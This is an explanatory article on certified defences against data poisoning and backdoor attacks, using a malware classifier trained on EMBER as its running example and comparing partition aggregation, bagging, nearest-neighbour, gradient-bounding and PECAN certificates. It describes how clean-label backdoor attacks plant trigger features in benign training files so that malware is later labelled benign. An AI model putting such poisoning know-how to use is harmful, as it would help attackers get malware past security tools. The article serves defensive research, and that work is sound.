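# Do certified defences against data poisoning hold when the attacker can change the whole input?

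## What a certificate against poisoning promises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data, the examples it learns from. An attacker who gets altered examples into that data can change the model's predictions without access to the model itself. Most defences work only against particular attacks, and attackers who adapt to them often break them, as Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) note in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Certified defences offer a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that a prediction cannot change as long as the attacker stays within stated limits. How useful the proof is in practice depends on those limits. Many proofs hold only if the attacker changes no more than a set number of features (single measurements, such as one pixel value) in an input, but a real attacker may be able to change most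 of them or write whole examples from scratch.

### A malware classifier and its suppliers

An antivirus company trains a classifier, a program that labels each file as malicious or benign. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that this training takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. The company therefore gets most of them from outside platforms. Anyone can submit a file to such a platform, which labels it by running a pool of existing antivirus engines over it. The company adds a small number of files that its own staff have vetted and trains on the combined set. Malware keeps changing, so the company must retrain with fresh files, and each retraining gives attackers another opportunity, as Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware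 Backdoors*.

Before training, software converts each file into a list of numbers called features. EMBER, a public dataset much used in this research, comes with a tool that does this for Windows programs. *RawMal-TF* (2025), which describes a newer malware dataset, gives examples of what the tool records: the number of sections in the file, how often each byte value occurs, which Windows functions the program imports, and how many web addresses or registry keys appear in its text. Utomo and colleagues use 2,381 features per file in the 2018 edition of EMBER and 2,568 in their portion of the 2024 edition. *EMBER2024* (2025) introduces the later edition, which covers more than 3.2 million files.

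An attacker who wants to get malware past this classifier can submit files to the platforms but can't control the labels, which come from the antivirus engines. Severi and colleagues devised an attack that works within this restriction. The attacker takes harmless programs, sets a group of features to chosen values, and submits the programs. The engines correctly label them benign, and during training the classifier learns to associate that combination of values with benign software. The attacker later releases malware with the same values, and the classifier labels it benign.

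The files that the attacker planted are called poisoned examples, as are existing training examples that an attacker alters or removes. The combination of values that the attacker later adds to the malware is the trigger, and an attack that uses both poisoned examples and a trigger is a backdoor attack. This is a "clean-label" attack because the planted files have correct labels. In a "dirty-label" attack, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines it, the attacker also changes the label of each poisoned example to the class that the trigger should produce. In their main comparison, Utomo and colleagues poison only 1% of the training examples and build the trigger from only 17 features in the 2018 data.

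Two simpler attacks each use only one part of this method. In trigger-less poisoning, the attacker changes the training data but not the test input (the file given to the trained classifier). In evasion, the attacker changes only the test input.

### The formal statement

Write A(D, x) for the label that a learning algorithm A gives to test input x after training on dataset D. Let S(D, r) be the set of all training sets that an attacker can make from D by tampering with at most r examples, and T(x, s) the set of all inputs that the attacker can make from x with a trigger of size at most s. The certificate that Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023) define in *PECAN*, a defence against backdoor attacks, then reads:

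for every D′ in S(D, r) and every x′ in T(x, s): A(D′, x′) = A(D, x)

The certificate covers every poisoned training set within the limits, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment with a known attack tests only a few. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in their paper on *BagFlip*, an earlier defence, note that if an attacker may alter ten of 1,000 training examples, more than 10³⁰ different training sets are possible. That is too many to check one by one, so the proof has to come from the way the defender builds the classifier. Setting s to zero turns the statement into a certificate against trigger-less poisoning, and setting r to zero turns it into one against evasion.

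In the formula, D is the clean dataset, but the antivirus company has only the data the platforms sent, which may be poisoned. This doesn't matter much, because if the poisoned set is within r changes of the clean one, the reverse is also true. Zhang and colleagues prove for PECAN that a defender can compute the certificate on the suspect data and the suspect input, and conclude that clean data and a clean input would have produced the same label.

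Some papers compare a different pair of predictions. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, a defence that adds random noise to the training data, certify that a test input containing the trigger gets the same label whether or not the training features carried the backdoor pattern. If the trigger would have fooled a cleanly trained classifier anyway, this certificate can be valid while the malware gets through. Defences that train many models on separate portions of the data and let them vote have a similar gap. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), they protect against backdoor attacks only on the assumption that the trigger fails when no training data are poisoned.

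That assumption can fail. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted a tennis ball into photographs of other things. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to label the results "tennis ball", even though nobody had poisoned its training data.

Each guarantee also depends on the conditions of its proof. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training starts from the same initial values and takes the examples in the same order with and without the attack, so its guarantee holds for one particular training run. The certificates of Jia and colleagues rely on random sampling and hold with a chosen level of confidence, whereas PECAN's are deterministic.

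Sosnin and colleagues also distinguish soundness from completeness, which people tend to confuse when they talk casually about "provable security". A method is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and complete if it finds a certificate whenever a true one exists. Many certified defences are sound but incomplete, so when one fails to certify a prediction, an attack may exist, or the proof technique may be too coarse to rule one out.

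### One prediction at a time

A certificate applies to a single prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, contrast this with an older kind of guarantee, which bounds a classifier's average accuracy on the assumption that test data and clean training data come from the same source. A bound on average accuracy gives a company no assurance about a particular file on a customer's machine. A certificate does, but its strength varies from file to file. The classifier's label for one file might survive several hundred poisoned examples, while its label for another might not survive one. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest number of poisoned examples, r, for which the proof holds.

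The formula also doesn't include the true label, so a certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same whether or not it is correct. The usual summary figure, certified accuracy, therefore counts only the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at the stated limits.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 files and the classifier gets 900 right, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. At the chosen limits it can certify 650 of its predictions, of which 600 are right and 50 wrong, so its certified accuracy is 60%. If the defence abstains, meaning it declines to give predictions it cannot certify, it gives none for the other 350 files, and the abstention rate is 35%. Abstaining is safer than guessing, but someone still has to decide whether those files may run. Widening the limits can lower certified accuracy but never raise it, because a proof that covers a stronger attacker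 also covers every weaker one.

Studies of actual attacks instead report the attack success rate, which they do not all define the same way. Utomo and colleagues use the share of triggered malware files that a clean model would have caught but the backdoored model classifies as benign. In the PECAN experiments, Zhang and colleagues count test inputs that the model labels correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. They leave out predictions on which the defence abstains, so a defence that abstains often can score well on their measure.

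### Three limits and three distances

Certificates against backdoor attacks involve up to three separate limits, and papers that describe their guarantees in similar words often set them quite differently.

The example limit, r, is the largest number of training examples the attacker may insert, remove or alter. Papers often state it as a share of the training set.

The training-change limit is how far each poisoned example may differ from the original. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives two main versions. In the bounded version, the attacker may change each affected example's features by at most a fixed distance, and its label by at most a second bound. In the replacement version, the attacker may remove some examples and add any others. Levine and Feizi set no training-change limit. Weber and colleagues set a single limit for the whole attack. They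 square the size of the pattern in each poisoned example, add up the squares, and bound the square root of the sum.

The trigger limit, s, is how far the attacker may change the test input. In *BagFlip*, Zhang and colleagues set the same limit for each training example and each test input, while PECAN limits changes to the test input but not how far each training example may be changed.

Some limit of this sort is unavoidable. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels, and a hat on another subject then pushed the classifier towards "cat". Every defence relies on assumptions, and a certified defence has to make them explicit, partly in the form of these limits.

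The last two limits require a measure of how much an input has changed, and three are in common use. The l0 distance is the number of features that differ. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any one feature. For example, a file with 5 sections, 2 web addresses, 0 registry keys and 7 file paths can be written as (5, 2, 0, 7).

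| Change to (5, 2, 0, 7) | Result | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 web addresses and 4 registry keys | (5, 5, 4, 7) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Add 1 to every feature | (6, 3, 1, 8) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Add 100 registry keys | (5, 2, 100, 7) | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The measures rank the changes in opposite orders. A trigger limit of one feature allows the 100 extra registry keys and excludes the gentle change in the middle row. An l2 limit of 2 does the reverse. The l2 and l0 distances also grow with the number of features changed. If an attacker moves all 2,381 features of an EMBER file by 0.1 each, on some common scale, the l-infinity distance is only 0.1, but the l2 distance is about 4.9 and the l0 distance is 2,381.

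Some triggers fit none of these measures well. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* gives the example of WaNet, an attack that warps an image slightly, and notes that it is not always possible to name a distance measure under which such a change is small.

### How many changes is one replacement?

Papers also differ in how they count a rewritten training example. Levine and Feizi measure tampering by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples that appear in only one of the two sets. Inserting or deleting an example adds one to this count. Rewriting an example adds two, because it counts as a deletion and an insertion. PECAN uses the same rule.

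Jia and colleagues count an attacker's changes by subtracting the number of examples the original and poisoned datasets share from the size of the larger one. If an attacker rewrites one file out of 1,000, the datasets still share 999, so the count is 1. An insertion or a deletion also counts as one. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues and *BagFlip* likewise count an altered example once.

A certified radius of 10 therefore covers five rewritten examples in one group of papers and ten in the other. The PECAN experiments on EMBER use 600,000 training examples, so an attacker who rewrites 0.1% of them alters 600. Each rewrite counts as two changes there, so a prediction needs a radius of at least 1,200 to be certified against this attack. The difference between the conventions often doesn't matter for the malware company, because an outside contributor mostly adds new files, and both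 conventions count an added file once.

### Four meanings of "the whole input"

With the limits separated, the idea of an attacker who changes the whole input splits into four.

| What the attacker does | In the malware case | Limit at issue |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Rewrites poisoned training examples completely | Submits programs built from scratch to the platforms | Training-change limit |
| (b) Replaces the entire test input | Presents any file at all in place of the original | Trigger limit, with no bound left |
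| (c) Moves every feature of the test input by a small amount | Shifts all 2,381 measurements slightly | Trigger limit: large in l0, possibly small in l2 or l-infinity |
| (d) Alters the same few features in every example | Tampers with the tool that counts registry keys | Example limit, which rises to the whole training set |

Case (c) has a well-known counterpart in images. In the "blending" attacks that Weber and colleagues describe, the attacker mixes a faint pattern, such as fixed random noise, into the whole picture.

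Case (d) comes from Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which gives the example of a sensor network where each sensor supplies one feature. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its reading in every training example and every test input, which poisons 100% of the training set but leaves most of each example intact. In a table of the training data with a row for each file and a column for each feature, the attacker in (a) rewrites some of the rows, while the attacker in (d) rewrites some of the columns. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore count altered columns. A feature altered in both the training data and the test input counts once, however many examples are affected.

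Whether certified defences hold depends on which of the four cases applies. In case (b), no classifier that ever gives two different labels can have a certificate. In the other three cases a certificate is possible, but its terms depend on which limits the defender chose.

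## The view that only the number of poisoned examples needs a limit

Several certified defences completely cover case (a), in which the attacker writes whole training examples from scratch. Their guarantees assume a limit on how many training examples the attacker inserts, removes or rewrites, but no limit on what those examples contain. If these defences work well enough in practice, a training-change limit is unnecessary.

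### One vote per poisoned example

The clearest case is deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced. The defender first chooses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. The defender then divides that number by k, the number of parts the training set is split into, and uses the remainder to assign the example to a part. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the number. The number must depend only on the example itself, so that adding, deleting or reordering other examples never moves it to a different part.

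The defender then trains a separate model on each part. This training has to be repeatable, so the defender sorts the examples within each part and fixes the random seed. At test time each of the k models votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one listed first wins.

Suppose an attacker inserts one training example, which goes into exactly one part. The other k − 1 parts are unchanged, so training on them produces the same models, which vote the same way. The attacker can therefore change at most one vote. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that the attacker controls that vote, so it holds whatever the example contains, whether that is a lightly edited file, a file built from scratch, or random noise with a false label. The same reasoning covers deleting an example.

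Each changed vote can cut the winner's lead by two, because the winning label loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. Write n(c) for the number of votes for the winning label c, and n(c′) for the votes for any other label c′. The certified radius is then

radius = ⌊ ( n(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of [ n(c′) + t(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and t(c′) is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list of labels and 0 otherwise. The t term deals with ties.

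If 150 of 250 models vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and 40 vote for various other labels, the lead is 90 and the radius is 45. After 45 insertions, the worst possible result is 105 votes each, and "cat" still wins because it comes first in the list. If "dog" came first, the radius would be 44. Replacing an example can change two votes, because it deletes an example from one part and may insert one into another. The prediction therefore survives 22 replacements under either order.

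An attacker who knows the hash function can steer a poisoned example into a chosen part, for instance by adjusting a few pixels. The proof already allows for this, because it assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different part whose model was voting for the winner. If all 45 insertions went to the same part, they could change only one vote.

Levine and Feizi tested the defence with a small image network on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The median radius below is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. The last column shows the equivalent number of complete rewrites, which is half the median radius.

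| Dataset | Parts (k) | Average examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Rewrites covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 224 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 254 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 10 |
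| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2 |

The radius cannot exceed k/2, so a large radius requires many parts, which leaves fewer examples for each model. Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 20 images each still give a good combined prediction. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the median radius. A guarantee against nine insertions into a training set of 50,000 covers a poisoning rate of about 0.02%, which is weak for a classifier that is right only 70% of the time even without poisoning.

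Certificates can cover more poisoned examples when the attacker is restricted. If an attacker can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and take labels only from its own part. With this variant and 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels. A certificate therefore doesn't need a training-change limit, but on harder tasks it is much weaker without one. The method fails against an attacker in case (d), who alters one feature in every example, because every part then contains altered examples.

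### Other ways of voting

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older technique that trains each model on a random sample of the training data. Jia and colleagues proved that it resists poisoning too. Each model gets k examples, which the defender draws at random from all n, returning each one before drawing the next. (Here k is the size of a sample, not the number of parts.) If an attacker has rewritten r of the n examples, the chance that a sample contains none of them is (1 − r/n)^k. In the worst case, every model whose sample does contain one switches from the winning label to the runner-up. Write p for the probability that a randomly sampled model votes for the winner and q for the probability that it votes for the runner-up. The prediction is safe as long as

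2 × [ 1 − (1 − r/n)^k ] < p − q

With 60,000 training examples, samples of 100 and a lead of 0.8, this holds for up to 305 rewritten examples, whatever the attacker put in them. Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the defender trains perhaps 1,000 models and estimates p and q from their votes. The guarantee therefore comes with a confidence level. Using 1,000 models and samples of 100, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 arbitrary changes to the training set. They also proved that certifying a larger radius from these probabilities requires assumptions about how the individual models learn.

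A drawback of random sampling is that one poisoned example may end up in many samples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replaced the random draw with several hash functions, each of which divides the data differently. This caps the number of models that any one example can reach. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) similarly extends partition aggregation, while keeping the guarantee deterministic. In finite aggregation, each part of the data feeds several models instead of one. A poisoned example can then change several votes, but the defender knows exactly which models it reaches and can count how many of them were voting for the winner.

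A nearest-neighbour classifier holds a vote without any such arrangement. It finds the training examples most similar to the test input and takes their most common label. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Jia, Liu and colleagues showed that this rule has its own certificate. Rewriting a training example corrupts at most one of the neighbours' votes, whereas it can corrupt two models in partition aggregation. A lead of 90 votes therefore withstands 22 rewrites in partition aggregation and 44 or 45 in a nearest-neighbour classifier, depending on how the latter breaks ties. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, Jia, Liu and colleagues report certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than partition aggregation's.

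Part of that gain comes from certifying test inputs jointly. Ordinary certificates treat each test input separately, as if the attacker could prepare a fresh poisoned dataset for every one, but a real attacker has to settle on a single dataset. Suppose three poisoned examples are enough to flip either of two predictions but not both together. Certifying the predictions separately gives a certified accuracy of zero, while certifying them jointly gives one half. For a classifier that takes a vote among all neighbours within a fixed distance, joint certification raised certified accuracy by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned MNIST examples. Chen and colleagues certify bagging jointly by solving an optimisation problem for the largest number of predictions that one attack can change. Joint certification helps if the attacker wants to damage the classifier generally, but it doesn't help the antivirus company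 if the attacker only needs one particular file to get through.

By far the largest improvement came from adding an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of descriptive numbers, that had been trained on other data. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, applied bagging to STL10, a set of photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images. With deep networks trained from scratch, the vote was 55.9% accurate, and its correct predictions withstood 2.8 poisoned examples on average. When they put in front an encoder that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million captioned images from the public internet, accuracy rose to 97.9% and the average rose to 68.8 poisoned examples.

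These certificates, however, assume a clean encoder. The limit on poisoned examples covers the 5,000 labelled photographs but not the 400 million captioned ones, which anyone who can publish an image online might have tampered with. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can poison encoders but treat the problem as outside their study. A defender who uses this method therefore relies heavily on a dataset that the certificate doesn't cover.

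### How many poisoned examples any learner can tolerate

The small radii on CIFAR-10 might reflect weak proofs or a limit that no defence can pass. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue for such a limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the best available learning method needs at least n clean examples to label a given test input reliably, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N.

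In the formal version, n is the size of the smallest training set from which some learner gives the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for every training-set size N and every learner, some attack reduces the chance of that label to the level of a random guess while changing, on average, at most a constant multiple of N/n examples. The attacker knows how the clean data are distributed and may insert and remove any examples.

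The supporting argument concerns two possible worlds in which the same test input has different correct labels. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event. If δ is 0.01, a learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to tell which world it is in, because each example provides so little evidence. But an attacker who changes about 1% of the examples can make data from the first world look exactly like data from the second, so the learner can't tell the worlds apart. A defender who doesn't already know which world is real can't find the inserted examples by inspecting the data, because each of them would be ordinary in the second world.

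Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in three simplified settings. In the first, inputs fall into clean clusters and the learner only has to match clusters to labels. In the second, the labels follow no pattern, so the learner has to memorise them. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points with a bell-curve spread. They don't prove it for learning problems in general.

If the conjecture is right, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence. A defender can split N examples into N/n parts of n examples, just enough for a model to learn the task. Most of the models then vote correctly, and the radius is a fixed fraction of N/n. Better voting schemes could increase that fraction, but any larger gain would require models that learn from fewer examples.

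Wang and colleagues tested this by adding stronger data augmentation (training on automatically altered copies of each image). Their models matched the earlier accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third of it on GTSRB, so they split the training data into proportionally more parts. At similar certified accuracy, partition aggregation could then tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

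They also offer a different explanation for the strong results of nearest neighbours. Jia and colleagues' classifiers compared images by the directions of their edges, a hand-designed description that makes learning from few examples easier. When Wang and colleagues used the same description in the base models for partition aggregation, the method's robustness on CIFAR-10 came close to that of nearest neighbours. This suggests that the advantage came more from the image description than from the voting rule. The encoder result on STL10 is consistent with this.

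The antivirus company therefore can't raise the share of poison it can tolerate by collecting more files. For partition aggregation, this follows without any conjecture. Even a unanimous vote of k models has a radius of only about k/2. To survive insertions equal to 1% of the training set, the share that Utomo and colleagues poisoned, k must be at least 2% of the number of examples, which leaves an average of at most 50 examples in each part. With 600,000 EMBER files, that means at least 12,000 models. Each has to learn to recognise malware from about 50 files, and almost all of them have to give the same label.

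### Bounding a single training run

Voting defences treat every model trained on a poisoned example as compromised. Another approach is to train one model on all the data and calculate how much the poisoned examples could have changed it. This suits a company that can't afford to train thousands of models or can't accept the loss of accuracy from splitting the data.

Neural networks usually learn in small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives how much and in which direction to change each of the network's parameters to reduce the error on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly. In Abstract Gradient Training, Sosnin and colleagues replace the single numbers in this process with intervals. For every parameter, the software keeps a lowest and a highest value that together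 enclose everything an allowed attack could have produced. At each step, it computes the possible range of each gradient, combines the ranges, and updates the intervals. After the last step, the defender runs a test input through the network using the final intervals. The prediction is certified if the same label scores highest for every combination of parameter values inside them.

The calculation depends on the assumed attacker. For the bounded attacker, the software calculates how much a permitted change could raise or lower each example's gradient, then adds the n largest effects to the total, where n is the maximum number of poisoned examples. These effects may be small if the attacker can change features by only a tiny amount.

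An unbounded attacker, who may replace n examples with anything at all, breaks the method in its basic form, because a sufficiently strange example can have an enormous gradient. Sosnin and colleagues therefore change the training procedure. They clip every entry of every gradient to lie between −κ and κ, where κ is a number that the defender chooses. However bizarre the n new examples are, they can then add at most nκ to the sum for any parameter. For a batch of b examples, the upper bound on the average gradient becomes

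( sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ ) / b

In a batch of 1,000 with κ set to 0.05, ten arbitrary new examples can shift the average by at most 0.0005 in either direction. A smaller κ makes the certificate tighter but also limits what the network can learn from genuine examples at each step. The guarantee applies only if the defender trained the network with the clipping.

The intervals are also wider than they need to be. The calculation treats each parameter separately, as though the attacker could choose a different set of n examples to poison for each one. It also lets the attacker poison n examples in every batch, although the final certificate covers only n in the whole dataset. The extra width builds up with each training step. Sosnin and colleagues found that they often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get meaningful guarantees, and that the guarantees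 were weaker for tasks with many classes than for tasks with two.

Sosnin and colleagues avoid the exaggeration in their later paper on exact certification (2026). They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker has changed it. A solver then searches for the most damaging attack, and also proves an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. Every attack it finds is one the attacker could actually carry out, so the certificate is exact once the solver finds an attack that does as much damage as the limit allows. If time runs out first, the limit still gives a valid but more cautious guarantee.

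This method also covers both attackers. In the unbounded version, a replacement example must lie inside a box of allowed values, but the defender can make the box as large as the whole input space. The method is hard to scale because the problem grows with every training step and every example in a batch. All the experiments use a single linear layer. The test with unbounded replacement used 80 training examples from Iris, a dataset of flower measurements with four features, and let the attacker replace eight of them. It compared how quickly different versions of the program approached the exact answer. In a separate test on 100 artificial data points, where the attacker could change only labels, the solver proved the exact worst case within an hour for up to five changed labels. For more than five, it returned only the cautious guarantee.

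On these small problems, the earlier interval methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified an accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those the interval methods had handled before. The exact method is therefore suited to tiny datasets, while the interval method works better when data are plentiful and training is short. Both show that a single model can have a certificate against arbitrary examples. Neither result on these small problems comes close to that of partition aggregation on MNIST, where the median certificate covers 254 rewritten images out of 60,000, so the practical case for limiting only the number of examples depends mainly on voting.

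### The same triggered input

All these certificates concern changes to the training data. A backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the test input, which would seem to call for a second limit. In their paper on nearest neighbours, Jia and colleagues avoid one by comparing the same pair of predictions as RAB. Write x′ for a test input that already contains the trigger. They certify that

for every D′ in S(D, r): A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′)

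The formula has the triggered input x′ on both sides and doesn't include the original input x, so it doesn't limit the distance between them. The trigger can be a small square in a corner, a faint pattern over the whole picture, or a change so large that nothing of the original remains. Any certificate that limits only the number of poisoned examples also covers backdoor attacks in this sense, because its proof holds for any input.

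This guarantee is useful because the antivirus company can count the votes on a suspicious file exactly as it arrives. If the lead is large enough, the company knows that no set of r poisoned examples is responsible for the label, so a backdoor attacker who stayed within that limit gained nothing on this file by poisoning the data.

But, as with RAB, the attacker may not need to poison the training data. Suppose they copy so many features of ordinary software into a piece of malware that cleanly trained models classify it as benign. Of 250 models, 240 vote "benign" and ten vote "malicious". The certified radius is at least 114, which is excellent by the standards of this field, but the classification is wrong and the company runs the malware.

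The experiments in the nearest-neighbour paper did little to test this gap. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering 25 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit and 100 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Certified accuracy was about the same with the trigger as without it because, Jia and colleagues explain, adding the square did not change the label that a clean classifier gave. They measured certified accuracy on triggered images with known labels, so such a change would have counted as an error, but they tested only this square. A real attacker can choose a trigger that fools a clean classifier, as the tennis ball did.

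The stronger certificate from the formal statement, A(D′, x′) = A(D, x), also requires a proof that A(D, x′) = A(D, x), which means that the trigger alone doesn't change the label a clean model gives. A limit on the number of poisoned examples isn't enough to prove this, because it has to hold even when there are none. PECAN proves it by placing a separate limit on the trigger.

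## The view that the trigger needs its own limit at test time

Defences that limit the trigger separately still let the attacker write training examples from scratch, but they certify that no permitted trigger can change the label, whether or not the training data is poisoned. Separate limits make sense for malware because an attacker can put anything in a file meant only for training, but the malware they release later has to keep working, which restricts how they can alter it.

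### How PECAN combines two proofs

PECAN puts an evasion certifier inside deep partition aggregation. An evasion certifier tries to prove that one trained network gives the same label to every input within a set distance of the original. The defender can use any existing certifier and any distance measure it supports.

The defender splits the training data by hash and trains one network on each part, as before. Networks trained in the usual way are hard to certify, so Zhang and colleagues mostly use the CROWN-IBP training method. It starts by reducing the network's ordinary errors and gradually shifts to reducing an upper bound on its errors under the worst permitted trigger. To defend against a three-feature trigger on EMBER, they trained 3,000 networks, each for three passes through its data with the ordinary objective, 180 with a mixture of the two, and 117 with the worst-case objective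 alone.

When a test input arrives, every network votes and the label with the most votes wins. The certifier then checks, for each network separately, whether its chosen label is sure to stay ahead of the others under any trigger within a given limit. If it is, PECAN marks the vote as certified. Otherwise it marks the network as abstaining, although the network's vote still counts in choosing the label.

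Write N1 for the number of certified votes for the winning label, N2 for the number of certified votes for the runner-up, and N3 for the number of uncertified networks. The certified radius, in insertions and deletions, is

radius = ⌊ ( N1 − N2 − N3 − t ) / 2 ⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up comes before the winner in the list of labels, and 0 otherwise. If the expression in the round brackets is negative, PECAN issues no certificate, because it can't rule out that a trigger alone would change the label. A radius of zero means that the label withstands every permitted trigger but might not withstand a single poisoned example. When the certifier succeeds on every network, N3 is zero and the formula becomes the one for deep partition aggregation.

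### Why the certificate holds

Suppose the attacker makes r insertions or deletions in the training data and adds a permitted trigger to the test input. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the votes of all N3 uncertified networks, since the trigger might change any of them.

It also gives the attacker every certified network whose part of the data has changed. At most r networks are affected, because each insertion or deletion changes one part. Their evasion certificates no longer help, since each applies only to the network trained on the original part, and training on the altered part may produce a different network.

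The remaining networks have a certificate and untouched training data. Retraining them produces the same networks, and each one gives the triggered input and the original the same label, so none of their votes can change.

The winner therefore keeps at least N1 − r votes, while the runner-up can reach at most N2 + N3 + r. The winner is safe as long as

N1 − r ≥ N2 + N3 + r + t

and solving for r gives the radius. The argument doesn't require the attacker to use the same trigger every time, or one that resembles anything in the poisoned examples. It therefore covers what Zhang and colleagues call dynamic backdoor attacks, in which the attacker puts different patches in different places.

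The formula needs a small correction when there are three or more labels. Zhang and colleagues choose the runner-up by its total votes, certified or not, and argue that it is always the attacker's best target. Suppose that "cat" comes first in the list of labels, and that PECAN certifies 61 votes for "cat" and 19 for "dog", while the other 20 networks vote "bird" without certificates. "Bird" is the runner-up, so N2 is zero and the formula gives a radius of 20. But 12 insertions could reduce "cat" to 49 votes and raise "dog" to 51, if the trigger also turned all 20 uncertified networks to "dog". Setting N2 to the largest certified count for any rival label gives the correct radius of 11. A malware classifier has only two labels, so the original formula is sound there.

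### What a wider trigger costs

Suppose the antivirus company divides 600,000 training files among 3,000 networks, about 200 files each, and then tests a piece of malware. The table shows the count for a narrow trigger limit and a wider one, with the same networks and file.

| | Narrow trigger limit | Wider trigger limit |
|---|---|---|
| Certified votes for "malicious" (N1) | 1,900 | 1,100 |
| Certified votes for "benign" (N2) | 300 | 200 |
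| Uncertified networks (N3) | 800 | 1,700 |
| N1 − N2 − N3 | 800 | −800 |
| Certified radius | 400 | No certificate |

With the narrow limit, 400 insertions could at worst produce a tie at 1,500 votes each. The radius is 400 if "malicious" comes first in the list and so wins the tie, but it would be 399 if "benign" came first. Replacing a file counts as two changes, so a radius of 400 covers 200 replaced files, or about 0.03% of the training set. With the wider limit, PECAN can't certify the file even against an attacker who has poisoned nothing.

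The size of the trigger doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the radius only by raising N3, as networks lose their evasion certificates. With two labels, the three counts add up to the total number of networks, N, so N1 − N2 − N3 equals 2 × N1 − N. Leaving ties aside, the radius here is N1 − 1,500. Each "malicious" vote that loses its certificate therefore lowers the radius by one, as much as one inserted file would use up. Under the wider limit, 800 of these votes lose their certificates, and the company could spare only 400. The 100 "benign" votes that also lose their certificates make no difference, because they already counted against the winner in the proof.

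CROWN-IBP is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a safe network, so some of the uncertified networks may be safe. Each safe network it misses lowers the radius as much as a vulnerable one does. A more precise certifier would miss fewer but take longer. Zhang and colleagues report that one such certifier, αβ-CROWN, needed 42 minutes to certify one image from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, across 100 networks.

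### Speed, small radii and forced abstention

PECAN is practical to run with the faster certifier and small networks. On one graphics processor, Zhang and colleagues trained 600 networks for MNIST in 5 hours and 3,000 in 10.5 hours. For EMBER, they trained 200 networks in 1.3 hours and 400 in 0.6 hours, with half as many passes through the data. The defender trains the networks once and can use them for any number of test inputs.

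Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the certified radii are small on CIFAR-10 and EMBER. They argue that PECAN is still useful alongside defences without proofs, which tend to miss attacks that use very little poison. They also note that PECAN with CROWN-IBP works only with simple networks and can't handle datasets as large as ImageNet. PECAN can use a larger network with PatchGuard++, a certifier designed for triggers that form a patch in an image. Replacing the plain vote with finite aggregation or a similar scheme could increase the radii.

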